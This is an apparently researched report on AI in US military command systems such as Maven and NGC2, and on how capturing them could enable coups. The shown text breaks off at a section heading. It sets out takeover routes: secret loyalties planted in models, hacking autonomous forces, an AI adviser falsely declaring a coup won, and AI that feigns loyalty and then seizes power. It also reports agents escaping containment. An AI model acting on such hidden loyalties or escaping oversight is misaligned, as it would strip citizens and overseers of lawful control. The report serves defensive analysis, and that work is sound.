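# Securing military command systems that use AI, and the risk of their capture

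## What command systems do and where AI now sits in them

Command and control, usually shortened to C2, means the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander learns the situation, decides, gives orders and sees that units carry them out. For most of the last century, commanders relied on radios, telephones, paper maps and large staffs. Armed forces now do much of this work in software. Since 2017 the United States has been adding artificial intelligence to it, at first to analyze drone video and more recently to suggest targets, draft plans and do headquarters paperwork.

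An enemy who gets into a command system can read it, break it or fill it with false information, and militaries have worried about that since the telegraph. A person who can direct armed force without lawful authority may also be able to take over the state. Capture means gaining the power to direct a command system, or the forces it directs, without lawful authority. It can lead to unconstitutional control, which is rule, or command of armed force, that an outsider or officeholder takes or keeps in breach of the constitution. Whether AI makes capture easier depends a good deal on which job the AI is doing, and the easiest way to see those jobs is to follow one target through the system.

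### From sensor report to damage assessment

Suppose a drone films a truck on a desert road, and the truck may be a missile launcher. In the US forces the video would probably end up in the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven is mainly a decision-support system: software that gathers data and proposes assessments, targets or plans for a human to approve. The think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public description of it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also demonstrated it in public in March 2026, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The work divides roughly like this:

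| Stage | Ordinary software | AI | What a human approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor report | Converts the feeds and plots them on one map | Marks objects in video and imagery | The label: is it a launcher? |
| Target nomination | Keeps the target's record, with friendly units and civilians nearby | Finds patterns among detections and can rank lists of targets | That this object is a target at all |
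| Choice of weapon | Works out distance, fuel and time to strike | Ranks the available aircraft or launchers; a language model may draft the plan | The weapon and the plan |
| Strike order | Sends the task to the unit | Has no necessary part | The strike |
| Strike | Tracks the aircraft and the weapon | Steers some uncrewed weapons | In a crewed aircraft, the release of the weapon |
| Damage assessment | Brings new imagery back to the map | Reads damage reports and can propose fresh targets | Whether to strike again |

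Most of the volume is in the first row. In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports come in incompatible formats. Before Maven, analysts compared them across disconnected systems, sometimes on printouts. Now a vision model draws a yellow box around an object, such as a truck, and an analyst accepts or rejects the detection.

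In Stanley's demonstration, three mouse clicks turned an object on the screen into a "detection" and moved it into a workflow. The system then offered ways of attacking it, and the user picked one. Some targets take longer to process. In a planned campaign, according to a second-hand account on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, staff also keep no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and protected sites, a specialist matches munitions to targets, and an operations team turns the plan into air tasking orders for about two days ahead.

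Anyone attempting capture would have to get past the human checks in the right-hand column, but there is little public evidence about them. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the Iran war that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported, but that statement leaves open how carefully they review each target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a Chatham House researcher who fears that approval could become a formality because people trust what the machine shows them, a habit known as automation bias. Staffing figures give this fear some support, since a small team can approve many targets but has fewer people to notice that something is wrong. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead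 of more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS.

### Four jobs for AI

AI's oldest job in command systems is recognising objects and merging reports. An error gives everyone who relies on the output a false picture, but the output doesn't include recommendations for action.

Command systems can also propose targets or plans. Since late 2024 Maven has included a large language model, Claude, whose maker Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over terms of use. Klare describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders), rank them by importance, and get a new list within minutes of the damage reports. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats this single official's estimate without giving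 a method for it.

AI also does staff work as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools and permissions that someone has given it. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee in May, reports more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. Many of them do routine but useful work. Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026) describes how specialists worked beside operators at Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, to prototype dozens of apps during the Iran war. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* summarises the same interview. One tool read State Department cables for news about bases and overflight rights. Another summarised the previous day for the commander in about 15 seconds,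 a job that had taken four or five people hours. About half of the 33 tools were still in use by the autumn. The figures for these tools come from the command itself.

A staff agent poses a different security problem from a wrong label on a map because it holds permissions. Whoever controls the agent can do anything those permissions allow, such as reading cables or writing text that a general will read.

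The remaining job is steering uncrewed weapons, and it is the only one that can replace the soldiers who apply force. Someone who captures a map, a list of suggestions or a staff agent must still persuade or trick pilots, gunners and infantry into acting. With enough weapons that steer themselves, they would no longer need those people. The public record doesn't show a US force of this kind today. Stanley describes Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project for drone swarms, as semi-autonomous and under test. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists LUCAS drones among the assets that US forces used against Iran, but the listing doesn't show how much those drones decide for themselves. Arguments about armies that need no soldiers therefore concern the future and need different evidence from arguments about Maven.

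### Maven in late 2026

Project Maven began in 2017 because US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command (the regional and functional headquarters that run US operations) now uses Maven. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and reports that it is now also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting.

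Maven Smart System has grown very fast. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference in September 2026 that the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Stanley anticipated more than three million in his testimony. He also told the subcommittee that everybody from the forward-deployed operator to the President uses one shared display, which is convenient for commanders but should concern security engineers.

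The whole Marine Corps has been able to get Maven Smart System accounts since 1 October 2026. Its earlier licence covered selected commands and worked only on SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network, according to Terrill in Military Times. The new licence covers the unclassified, secret and top secret versions, according to a source in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The Marines have also replaced manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application, so the platform now carries units' reports as well as the operational picture that headquarters see.

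The Marine Corps message describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated. Stanley called it Palantir's software-as-a-service product in his demonstration. Both may be true, since the Pentagon owns the data and interfaces, but an overseer would want to know which description applies when Palantir changes the code.

The Pentagon signed the first contract for the Maven Smart System in May 2024, for $480 million over five years, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). CSIS gives a figure of $2.3 billion, which also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform.

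In a memorandum on 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, decided to make Maven permanent. He ordered officials to turn it into a "program of record", a formal acquisition programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* describes the terms. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's long-running plan to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services and their allies. Feinberg moved control of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to Stanley's office. He also made the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate the authorising official, which accepts the security risk of a military information system and permits its use. Responsibility for judging Maven safe therefore changed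 hands during a war, while the number of users was doubling. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that such haste had probably left "a lot of flaws in there on the security side", but gave no example.

It is unclear what happened to the deadline. In August a Pentagon official said only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control, and people close to the work complained to DefenseScoop that the department had disclosed little about progress beyond fragmented deployments.

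The same former official said that a platform through which commanders direct forces is "fundamentally different" from one that shows the situation and shares intelligence. This distinction matters more than the budget status. The official treated directing forces through Maven as a future possibility, but CSIS describes a user picking an aircraft and ordering the strike from the same screen, which suggests that Maven already has this role, at least in part.

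It is harder to establish what Maven achieved in Iran than how many people use it. Terrill attributes the best-known claim to unnamed Defense Department officials, who said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The number of strikes is plausible. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, conservatively estimated that US and Israeli forces together hit around 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, and CENTCOM counted about 6,000 US targets in 13 days. But these counts don't show how much of the work Maven did. Manson told Democracy Now! that the first day's thousand targets were "not exclusively down to AI", and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Stanley testified that Maven and a companion data platform enabled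 strikes on more than 13,000 targets. The same testimony describes the time saved as days cut to seconds in one place and weeks cut to hours in another, presumably for different parts of the process.

There is better evidence that staffs used the system heavily. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that classified use rose by 89 percent month on month during the campaign, and that use peaked at about 20 billion tokens in a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

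### The Army's own system

Maven developed in the higher headquarters, while Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's system for its fighting formations, from the individual soldier up to a corps. The Army had separate software for artillery, logistics and airspace. NGC2 puts all of it on a common data layer that any approved application can draw from, and lets units run AI tools on top.

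The Army tested NGC2 prototypes for ten months with two divisions, the 4th and the 25th. In May 2026 the 4th ran the system with over 2,500 devices and 40 applications under simulated cyber and electromagnetic attack, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). After a larger trial in the Californian desert, the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale. The division's commander was more reserved, calling it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). A 2025 Army security memo had criticised an early version much more sharply.

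More than 60 companies contribute to the system. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, leads the data layer with Lattice, alongside Palantir's Foundry and a data platform from Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin runs the 25th Division's version. On 30 September Anduril won a contract that starts at $162.8 million and could reach $1.8 billion over five years. The company's first task is to extend the system to I Corps, whose units are thousands of miles apart across the Indo-Pacific. Two weeks later Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reported another $93.6 million for nine companies that write applications.

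The two systems are not clearly separated. The Army is also teaching its officers to use Maven, which automates tasks they used to do in older command-post software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Palantir supplies part of both systems.

### Other countries, and civilian government

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for its operational headquarters, and CSIS counts NATO allies among the users of the American version. Ukraine's own system, Delta, merges drone video, sensor data and unit reports on a shared map. Volunteers started it and the defence ministry now runs it, so Ukraine depends less on a foreign company for its basic picture of the war. Much less is public about China's systems. Chinese military writers discuss "intelligentised" warfare at length, and military purchasing notices ask for decision-support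 software. These sources are fair evidence of what the Chinese military wants, but poor evidence of what its command posts use today.

The same kinds of tool have reached civilian offices. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a Pentagon team built an agent for the White House's World Cup task force, with staff from the FBI and the Coast Guard, and it cut the time to file a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Palantir also works with the Department of Homeland Security and the Internal Revenue Service. These uses are not sinister in themselves, but anyone trying to hold power unlawfully would want the civilian systems as well as the military ones, because ruling a country takes more than soldiers.

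### What security has to protect

Security engineers usually begin with three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information. AI complicates this, because it can work out a secret that appears in no document. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave MeriTalk a hypothetical case: give a model maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected, and ask which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer may be more sensitive than anything that went in. (Lee's company sells security products, but the point stands without him.)

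Integrity means that information is correct and nobody has altered it without permission. On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. Nobody has reported any tampering with the maps. But successful tampering could have produced the same result, and the people approving the strike would have seen the same information on their screens.

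Availability means that the system works when people need it. Early in the same war, Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley's testimony. NGC2's designers address part of this risk by giving units several ways to connect, including satellites, private 5G and ground links, so that a division can still communicate if it loses one.

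Two further checks concern people. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes what that person may do. Suppose a brigade command post receives a request for artillery fire on a village crossroads, in a captain's name. Authentication checks whether the request really came from that captain, and authorisation checks whether the captain can order fire there. A request can pass one check and fail the other. The Marine Corps rule on Maven is an example of authorisation, since it gives Marines accounts only on the networks they already have permission to use. AI agents need both checks as well.

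These terms help separate disruption, deception and capture, which the word "hacking" lumps together. Disruption stops a command system from working, for example through jamming or a missile strike on a data centre. Deception feeds false information to a working system, so that the lawful commander gives a genuine order for a bad reason. In capture, someone without lawful authority gains the power to direct the system or the forces behind it. The three can overlap, since a forged order deceives the unit that receives it and gives the forger control of that unit for as long as it obeys. They still require different defences, because spare radio links do nothing against a forged order. Authentication should catch the forger, but it can't stop a general or head of government who has decided to break the constitution, because they hold real rank and valid credentials.

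## Judging how capture could lead to unconstitutional control

A general or head of government who decides to break the constitution can't hold a capital alone. They need some armed people to act for them and nearly everyone else with a weapon to stay out of the way. A captured command system could help with either, by supplying forces that obey the plotter or by making resistance look pointless to the others.

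### How coups work without AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, distinguishes two main kinds of coup in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers send troops to occupy important buildings, threaten whoever might resist and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state who came to office lawfully removes the checks on the office one at a time, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of a complete executive coup. He says mature democracies have a very good record against military coups and a weaker one against executive coups.

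A military coup needs troops for a day or two, whereas an executive coup needs cooperative officials for years and may need troops only at the end, if somebody tries to stop it.

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, gives the most useful account of why some military coups succeed and others collapse within hours. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. Older writers treated it as a small battle, which the better organised side wins, or as a violent election, which the more popular side wins. In Singh's account, an officer who hears about a coup at five in the morning doesn't know who is winning. Backing the loser may mean prison or a firing squad, so he tries to guess which side his colleagues will take, while they try to guess the same about him.

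An invented example illustrates how strong this pull can be. Suppose a colonel prefers the government. Backing the government is worth 3 to him if it survives, and backing the coup is worth 1 if it succeeds. He loses 10 if he backs the losing side, whichever side that is. If he gives the coup a chance *p* of succeeding, staying loyal is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, and joining is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*). Joining is better once *p* passes 13/24, or about 54 percent. With no penalty for backing the loser, he would stay loyal until *p* reached 75 percent. As the penalty grows, his choice depends less on his politics and more on what he believes about his colleagues.

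Singh tested the theory on all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. He also used hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, according to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. The historian Danny Orbach recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and both gave them reason to back the likely winner. This also helps explain why coups are seldom bloody, since officers don't want their soldiers to die for a lost cause.

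The theory also helps explain two other patterns. Plotters nearly always try to seize the radio or television station, because a broadcast tells every officer the same thing at once and each officer knows that the others heard it. Coups by generals succeed more often than coups by captains, because a general can call the senior commanders together and tell them that everyone present has already agreed. If nobody objects, each of them leaves believing it.

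Singh's most striking case is the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had the support of the military's top leaders and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side spread the story that they were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey and cancelled their attack on the parliament, and the coup failed.

Singh's critics have good points. Orbach objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from one country, and that a sample starting in 1950 leaves out Germany in 1944 and Japan in 1936. In Germany, the plotters kept assuring officers that the whole army had joined them, but nobody could believe this once it became known that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo, the rebels did well for some hours, until the emperor ordered his generals to put them down. Ideology limited what officers in both countries could believe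 about one another. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast from it, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz adds a case from Singh's own material. The Ghanaian plotters of 1967 controlled the message very well, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway.

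Singh's theory can explain most of this, since the emperor's order and Erdoğan's call both changed what officers expected each other to do. But the cases also show that a false claim of victory has to be believable, and that controlling one channel of communication isn't enough if the other side has another.

The success rate of coups stays close to one half. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that, because plotters choose when to move, this rate measures how much risk they will accept and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. If he is right, a technology that made coups easier would first increase the number of attempts, while the share that succeed would hardly change.

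It is also uncertain how far this applies to a country like the United States. By Singh's count, 80 percent of sub-Saharan African countries and 67 percent of Latin American ones had at least one coup attempt in those fifty years, while established democracies had very few. The theory suggests that these democracies are stable because their soldiers expect other soldiers to stay loyal, but nobody knows how much it would take to change that expectation.

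### The 2025 argument

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a coup plotter's need for human supporters.

Today, even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. This is why a plotter has to worry about what other people believe.

The second premise is a forecast that AI will come to outperform the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that robots will be able to do a soldier's whole job. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and company leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. It also estimated that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions of copies of such a system, or even billions.

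The next premise is that governments and armed forces will replace people with these systems. In this account, military competition is likely to speed up the replacement, and a war or an emergency is likely to weaken scrutiny of it. This premise is more about institutions than technology, and former soldiers tend to object to it.

The fourth premise is that a few people could end up controlling the machines. A leader might have them built to obey him openly. A developer might give them a secret loyalty, meaning a disposition, planted without the users' knowledge, to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. These possibilities make each other easier, since an executive whose engineers are AI systems that obey only him can have them plant a secret loyalty in the next model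 without persuading any human colleagues.

Finally, the plotter needs only part of the force. Historically, a few battalions have been enough when they could keep the others from intervening. Davidson told AXRP that if 10 percent of an automated force were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent would be enough. This is the part of the argument that best fits the history of coups. It also creates a problem for designers, because a robot that stops whenever it is unsure looks safe in most situations, but a plotter would want the forces he doesn't control to behave that way.

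In 2025, Forethought wrote that all the risk factors "depend on AI capabilities being much more advanced than they are today". AI has since become more capable at hacking. In 2026, AI agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them, broke into companies and probed government websites. There has been much less progress toward robots replacing soldiers, another of Forethought's premises.

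### Four routes through military AI

The simplest route to unconstitutional control is a command structure that favours one person. A military buys autonomous weapons whose software places the head of state's orders above the law, or leaves it unclear which comes first. The head of state then orders the parliament closed, and the machines carry out the order. This would also require an autonomous force equivalent to a few battalions, close enough to the capital to act there.

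The public record shows no such force in 2026, but military AI already follows instructions and leaves the question of legality to its human operators. This rule is sensible while there are human operators, but if an army removes them and keeps the rule, nothing in the system is left to object. Davidson thinks that current US law might allow the military to program robot soldiers simply to follow the commander-in-chief. The military could also remove the officers between the commander-in-chief and the soldiers. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, companies and battalions mainly because of the limits of human cognition. AI could loosen those limits, and each layer that an army removes takes away people who might have questioned an order.

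With secret loyalties, the order to seize power would come from outside the chain of command. The weapons would pass their tests and obey lawful orders for years, until the person they secretly served gave that order. This route requires the same autonomous force, plus a planted loyalty that survives inspection. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that hide their aims. Researchers at Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that planting it in a prominent model without colleagues noticing would be very difficult. They expect both to change once AI does most of the work of building AI, although detection should improve too.

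A plotter could also hack an autonomous force that someone else had built properly. This would require wide deployment, a large advantage in hacking skill, and software flaws shared by many of the weapons, so that finding one flaw gives access to most of them. The American Conservative's *Time to Get Paranoid About Androids?* describes a small-scale version at a security conference in Shanghai, where researchers took over a commercial humanoid robot on stage and made it knock down a mannequin. The robot then infected others nearby over its wireless link. The article is a humorous opinion column about household robots, so it shows at most that the mechanism is physically possible. In 2026, attackers have become much more capable, but most of the military equipment they could hack, such as crewed tanks, can't fight without a crew, which the hacker wouldn't control.

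The last of the four routes is a hidden build-up, which doesn't depend on the military adopting AI. An executive or senior official uses AI to design weapons and automated factories to make them, so hardly anyone knows about them. In one illustration, a company replaces all its employees, fills factories with general-purpose robots, and makes an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break it up. This route would require AI that does years of weapons research in months and factories that run without people, and nobody has publicly demonstrated either.

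Some evidence also suggests that the physical half would be slow. For *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, interviewed officials, soldiers and engineers about what holds military AI back. He found that to mass-produce autonomous drones, the United States would need to expand manufacturing hugely and replace Chinese components for which no substitutes yet exist. Because this evidence is based on today's factories and Forethought's scenario assumes AI that can redesign them, it is a better guide to the next few years than to what could eventually happen.

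### A coup that the computer says is over

Forethought describes another scenario, which does not require robots. In it, a military has come to rely on AI for strategic advice, and most officers use the same system because it is better than its rivals. A handful of senior officers who want to remove the civilian government hack into it. The system then tells all military personnel at the same moment that the coup has broad support in the forces and has already succeeded. The conspirators occupy the key buildings, and nobody in the military seriously resists.

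This is Singh's theory with an AI adviser in place of the radio station. Its preconditions are also much closer to being met than those of the other routes. Maven's users already share one display, and AI has begun to do a staff's central job, which is building courses of action, the alternative plans a staff puts before its commander. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes officers at Nellis Air Force Base giving an AI system this task in 2025.

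It is much less clear that officers would believe such a system about who governs the country. Its accuracy about radar sites would give them no reason to trust it on that subject, and a sudden message about a new government would probably make them call others to check. A false picture of the situation seems more dangerous than false advice. If the shared map showed several brigades moving towards the capital and no one moving to stop them, an officer would infer that a takeover was under way without being told, and officers elsewhere would see the same map. Marine units' reports already pass through Maven, so tampering with those reports could in principle produce such a picture.

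Even so, the plotters would face the same problems as the plotters in Turkey. Officers could discover the deception through their phones, television and friends in other units. It might last an hour or two, which could be long enough to matter in a coup, but only if soldiers were occupying buildings in the meantime.

A plotter with lawful access could also use today's systems as designed. Planning a coup takes staff work, and anyone who does it might report the plot. Maven is meant to improve efficiency by letting a very small targeting cell do the work of a large one, but a similar reduction in staff would make a conspiracy easier to hide, because 20 planners can keep a secret more easily than hundreds. AI could also aid an executive coup more gradually, by helping a government watch its opponents or find legal grounds for prosecuting them.

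For now, capturing military AI systems could assist a coup but would not supply it with troops, so the outcome would still depend on what people in uniform decide to do. Steckler describes the US military's AI as mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and reports that drones still need a good deal of work from their pilots.

### Who might capture a command system

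Of the likely captors, a foreign state probably has the best hackers but the least chance of governing afterwards, because officers have little reason to join a side they believe is foreign. The state's most plausible aims are to disrupt the system or deceive its users. If it wanted to change the government, it would do better to help a domestic plotter and stay hidden.

An insider at a supplier can change the software or cut off a service. Something close to a cutoff happened in Ukraine in 2026, when someone in the United States slowed Starshield, the government version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network, and Ukrainian interceptors stopped working, according to ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*. People have blamed both the US administration and Elon Musk. The episode shows how much harm a supplier or its government can do from a distance, but slowing the network didn't let anyone in America give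 orders to a Ukrainian drone unit. To direct forces, a supplier's insider would need autonomous weapons and a loyalty planted in their software. The leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to attempt this, according to Forethought.

An officer has rank, credentials and troops who are used to obeying, which the first two lack. Singh's findings suggest that rank matters most, because it brings influence over what other officers hear. Someone who administers the command system may now have a little of that influence without the rank. Singh's data end in 2000, so they don't show how much this influence matters.

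The head of government is the hardest captor to recognise, because there may be no break-in to detect. The credentials are real and most of the orders will be lawful. Capture happens when the orders exceed the office's authority and the system carries them out anyway. Today, the main obstacle is the people who receive the orders. Davidson describes American military personnel as very strongly opposed to breaking the law, and notes that President Trump ran into friction when he wanted their help against protests. An automated force would not resist unlawful orders unless someone designed it to.

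The remaining candidate is the AI system itself. It would have no rank or legal standing, and soldiers would have no reason to follow it if they knew what it was. It would need to command machines, or people who believed its orders came from someone else. Forethought also describes a combined case, in which a human plotter stages a coup with AI that only appears loyal, and the AI later takes power for itself.

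### How hard is it to seize force?

Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than people in AI safety tend to assume. He is responding to writers such as Ajeya Cotra, who has described a rogue swarm of agents taking over an AI company whose systems governments and militaries have come to depend on. In his view, an AI would have to want power, be physically able to defeat or deter militaries, and find humans careless enough to let it. It could then take over the existing arsenal, build its own, or get the military to stand down.

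Steckler writes about an AI acting for itself, while Forethought writes mainly about people using AI. A president or general starts with lawful authority and a responsive staff, but an AI has to obtain both. Steckler's objections are therefore strongest against capture by hacking or by an AI itself, and weakest against capture by an officeholder.

He begins with the size of the US military, which has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and thousands of tanks and artillery pieces. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which someone defeats the military, but most coups don't involve that. A small force acts in the capital while a large one stays in barracks. In Capozza's model, a side's weight comes from its arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and numbers alone add nothing. Successful plotters have usually taken the third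 of Steckler's approaches, getting the military not to fight back.

He also points out that most of this equipment is locked up, has human operators and isn't connected to the internet. As a company commander he was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and he says that even a swarm of AI agents that controlled the whole internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. This seems right about remote hacking, and nothing in Forethought's report contradicts it for the present. The argument is weaker against false orders, because the crew with access to a helicopter also receives instructions through a command system and will fly if it believes they are genuine.

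There is hardly any dispute about today's drones. The "AI-enabled" drones now in service mostly have pilots, use narrow AI, and need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. Forethought also said that existing systems weren't autonomous or widespread enough for anyone to stage a coup by hacking them. Forethought and Steckler disagree about how soon that will change.

Steckler expects it to take a long time and gives examples of military inertia. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and part of the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. But the number of Maven users roughly doubled in nine months of 2026. Steckler acknowledges in the earlier paper that software spreads faster than hardware, and that a total war with an equal opponent would reduce most of the barriers, though he thinks some industrial and technical limits would remain.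 His examples are good evidence that robot battalions won't arrive by surprise next year, but not about how soon most officers will depend on one AI system for their picture of events, because that is already happening.

His broadest argument is that although no single obstacle is insurmountable, a takeover requires so many unlikely events that the whole sequence is improbable. If there are five steps, each with an even chance and each independent of the others, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. But the steps may have a common cause. Suppose that a major war has an even chance, and that each step has a 90 percent chance if the war comes and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Each step taken alone still has an even chance, but the chance of all five is now about 30 percent. (The figures are made up.) Forethought thinks that crises would both speed up deployment and weaken scrutiny,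 and Steckler's concession about total war also suggests a common cause. The individual steps may still be far less likely than even, and no one has good figures for them.

In his account, the slow pace would also give the world time to become more alert to the risks. Scott Alexander replies to this kind of reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*. He argues that an AI that wanted power could wait and behave well while companies and governments deployed it everywhere and let it do most of the real work for the officials who remained. There would be no seizure of power for anyone to notice. This is a scenario rather than evidence, and it assumes that the humans who checked the AI found nothing they were willing to act on. But it does show that delay protects people only if they use the time to check the AI.

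Much of this disagreement is about facts that someone could find out. One is how many armed systems can complete a mission without a crew, and how fast that number is growing. Another is whether mass production of such weapons still depends on foreign parts and human workers. An ordinary headquarters exercise should also show how often officers check a surprising report on the shared display against a second source, and how long they take to do it. The exercise would need no new technology, and an overseer would learn more from it about the advice-system scenario than from further argument. No exercise will show how soldiers would behave in a real constitutional crisis, though that is also a factual question.

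Other differences are about priorities. Steckler worries that dramatic takeover stories will lead security professionals to dismiss the subject, and he would rather argue from present dangers whose remedies also help against distant ones. He may well be right about how those professionals would react. But people will choose whom an army's future machines must obey, and they can choose badly, so that choice isn't something to forecast.

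### Routes, preconditions and early signs

The table also includes executive coups, in which AI replaces or monitors officials more than soldiers. The early signs are inferred from the preconditions, and nobody has tested them as predictors. Most also have innocent explanations. In September 2026, for example, ChinaTalk's military panel discussed an "AI Force", a separate branch for military AI modelled on Special Operations Command. A government might want such a branch for good reasons, but it could also put many systems under one commander, so an overseer should ask who could give it orders and who could stop them.

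| Route | What it requires | Position in 2026 | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command rules that favour one person | An autonomous force the size of a few battalions; software that puts one person's orders first | No such force on the public record; systems already leave legality to human operators | Contracts that name one officeholder as the final authority; removal of second approvals; autonomous units moved outside the normal chain of command |
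| Secret loyalties | The same force; a planted loyalty that survives inspection | Demonstrations in research models only | One company both builds and vets the systems; auditors can't see the training data; AI does most development with few human reviewers |
| Hacking of an autonomous force | Wide deployment; shared flaws; a large advantage in hacking | Attackers are improving quickly; most weapons still need crews | The same software across most weapons; offline equipment newly connected; a small group with sole access to the best hacking tools |
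| Hidden build-up of forces | Very fast AI weapons research; factories with almost no workers | Neither shown publicly | Weapons purchases outside normal oversight; unexplained orders for drone parts; robot factories closed to inspectors |
| Compromised advice or a false picture | Most officers rely on one system; plotters can alter it; some real troops take part | Heavy reliance on Maven; no public evidence of its use in a plot | Fewer checks by phone or liaison officer; one product displacing all others; unexplained differences between the display and units' own reports |
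| Executive coup with AI assistance | A cooperative or automated civil service; AI that opponents can't match | Governments use AI for office work; AI that could replace most officials remains a forecast | AI replacing staff in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions; leaders exempt from the logging that applies to everyone else |

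## Finding and reducing single points of failure

Several routes to capture work only if many weapons or officers depend on the same thing, such as one software supplier or one shared display. A single point of failure is one person, credential, model, server or supplier whose compromise would affect most of the force. Finding these points requires someone to trace the dependencies, because organisation charts are a poor guide to them. The people who reset passwords or publish software updates usually rank low and give no orders.

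### Tracing what each part can reach

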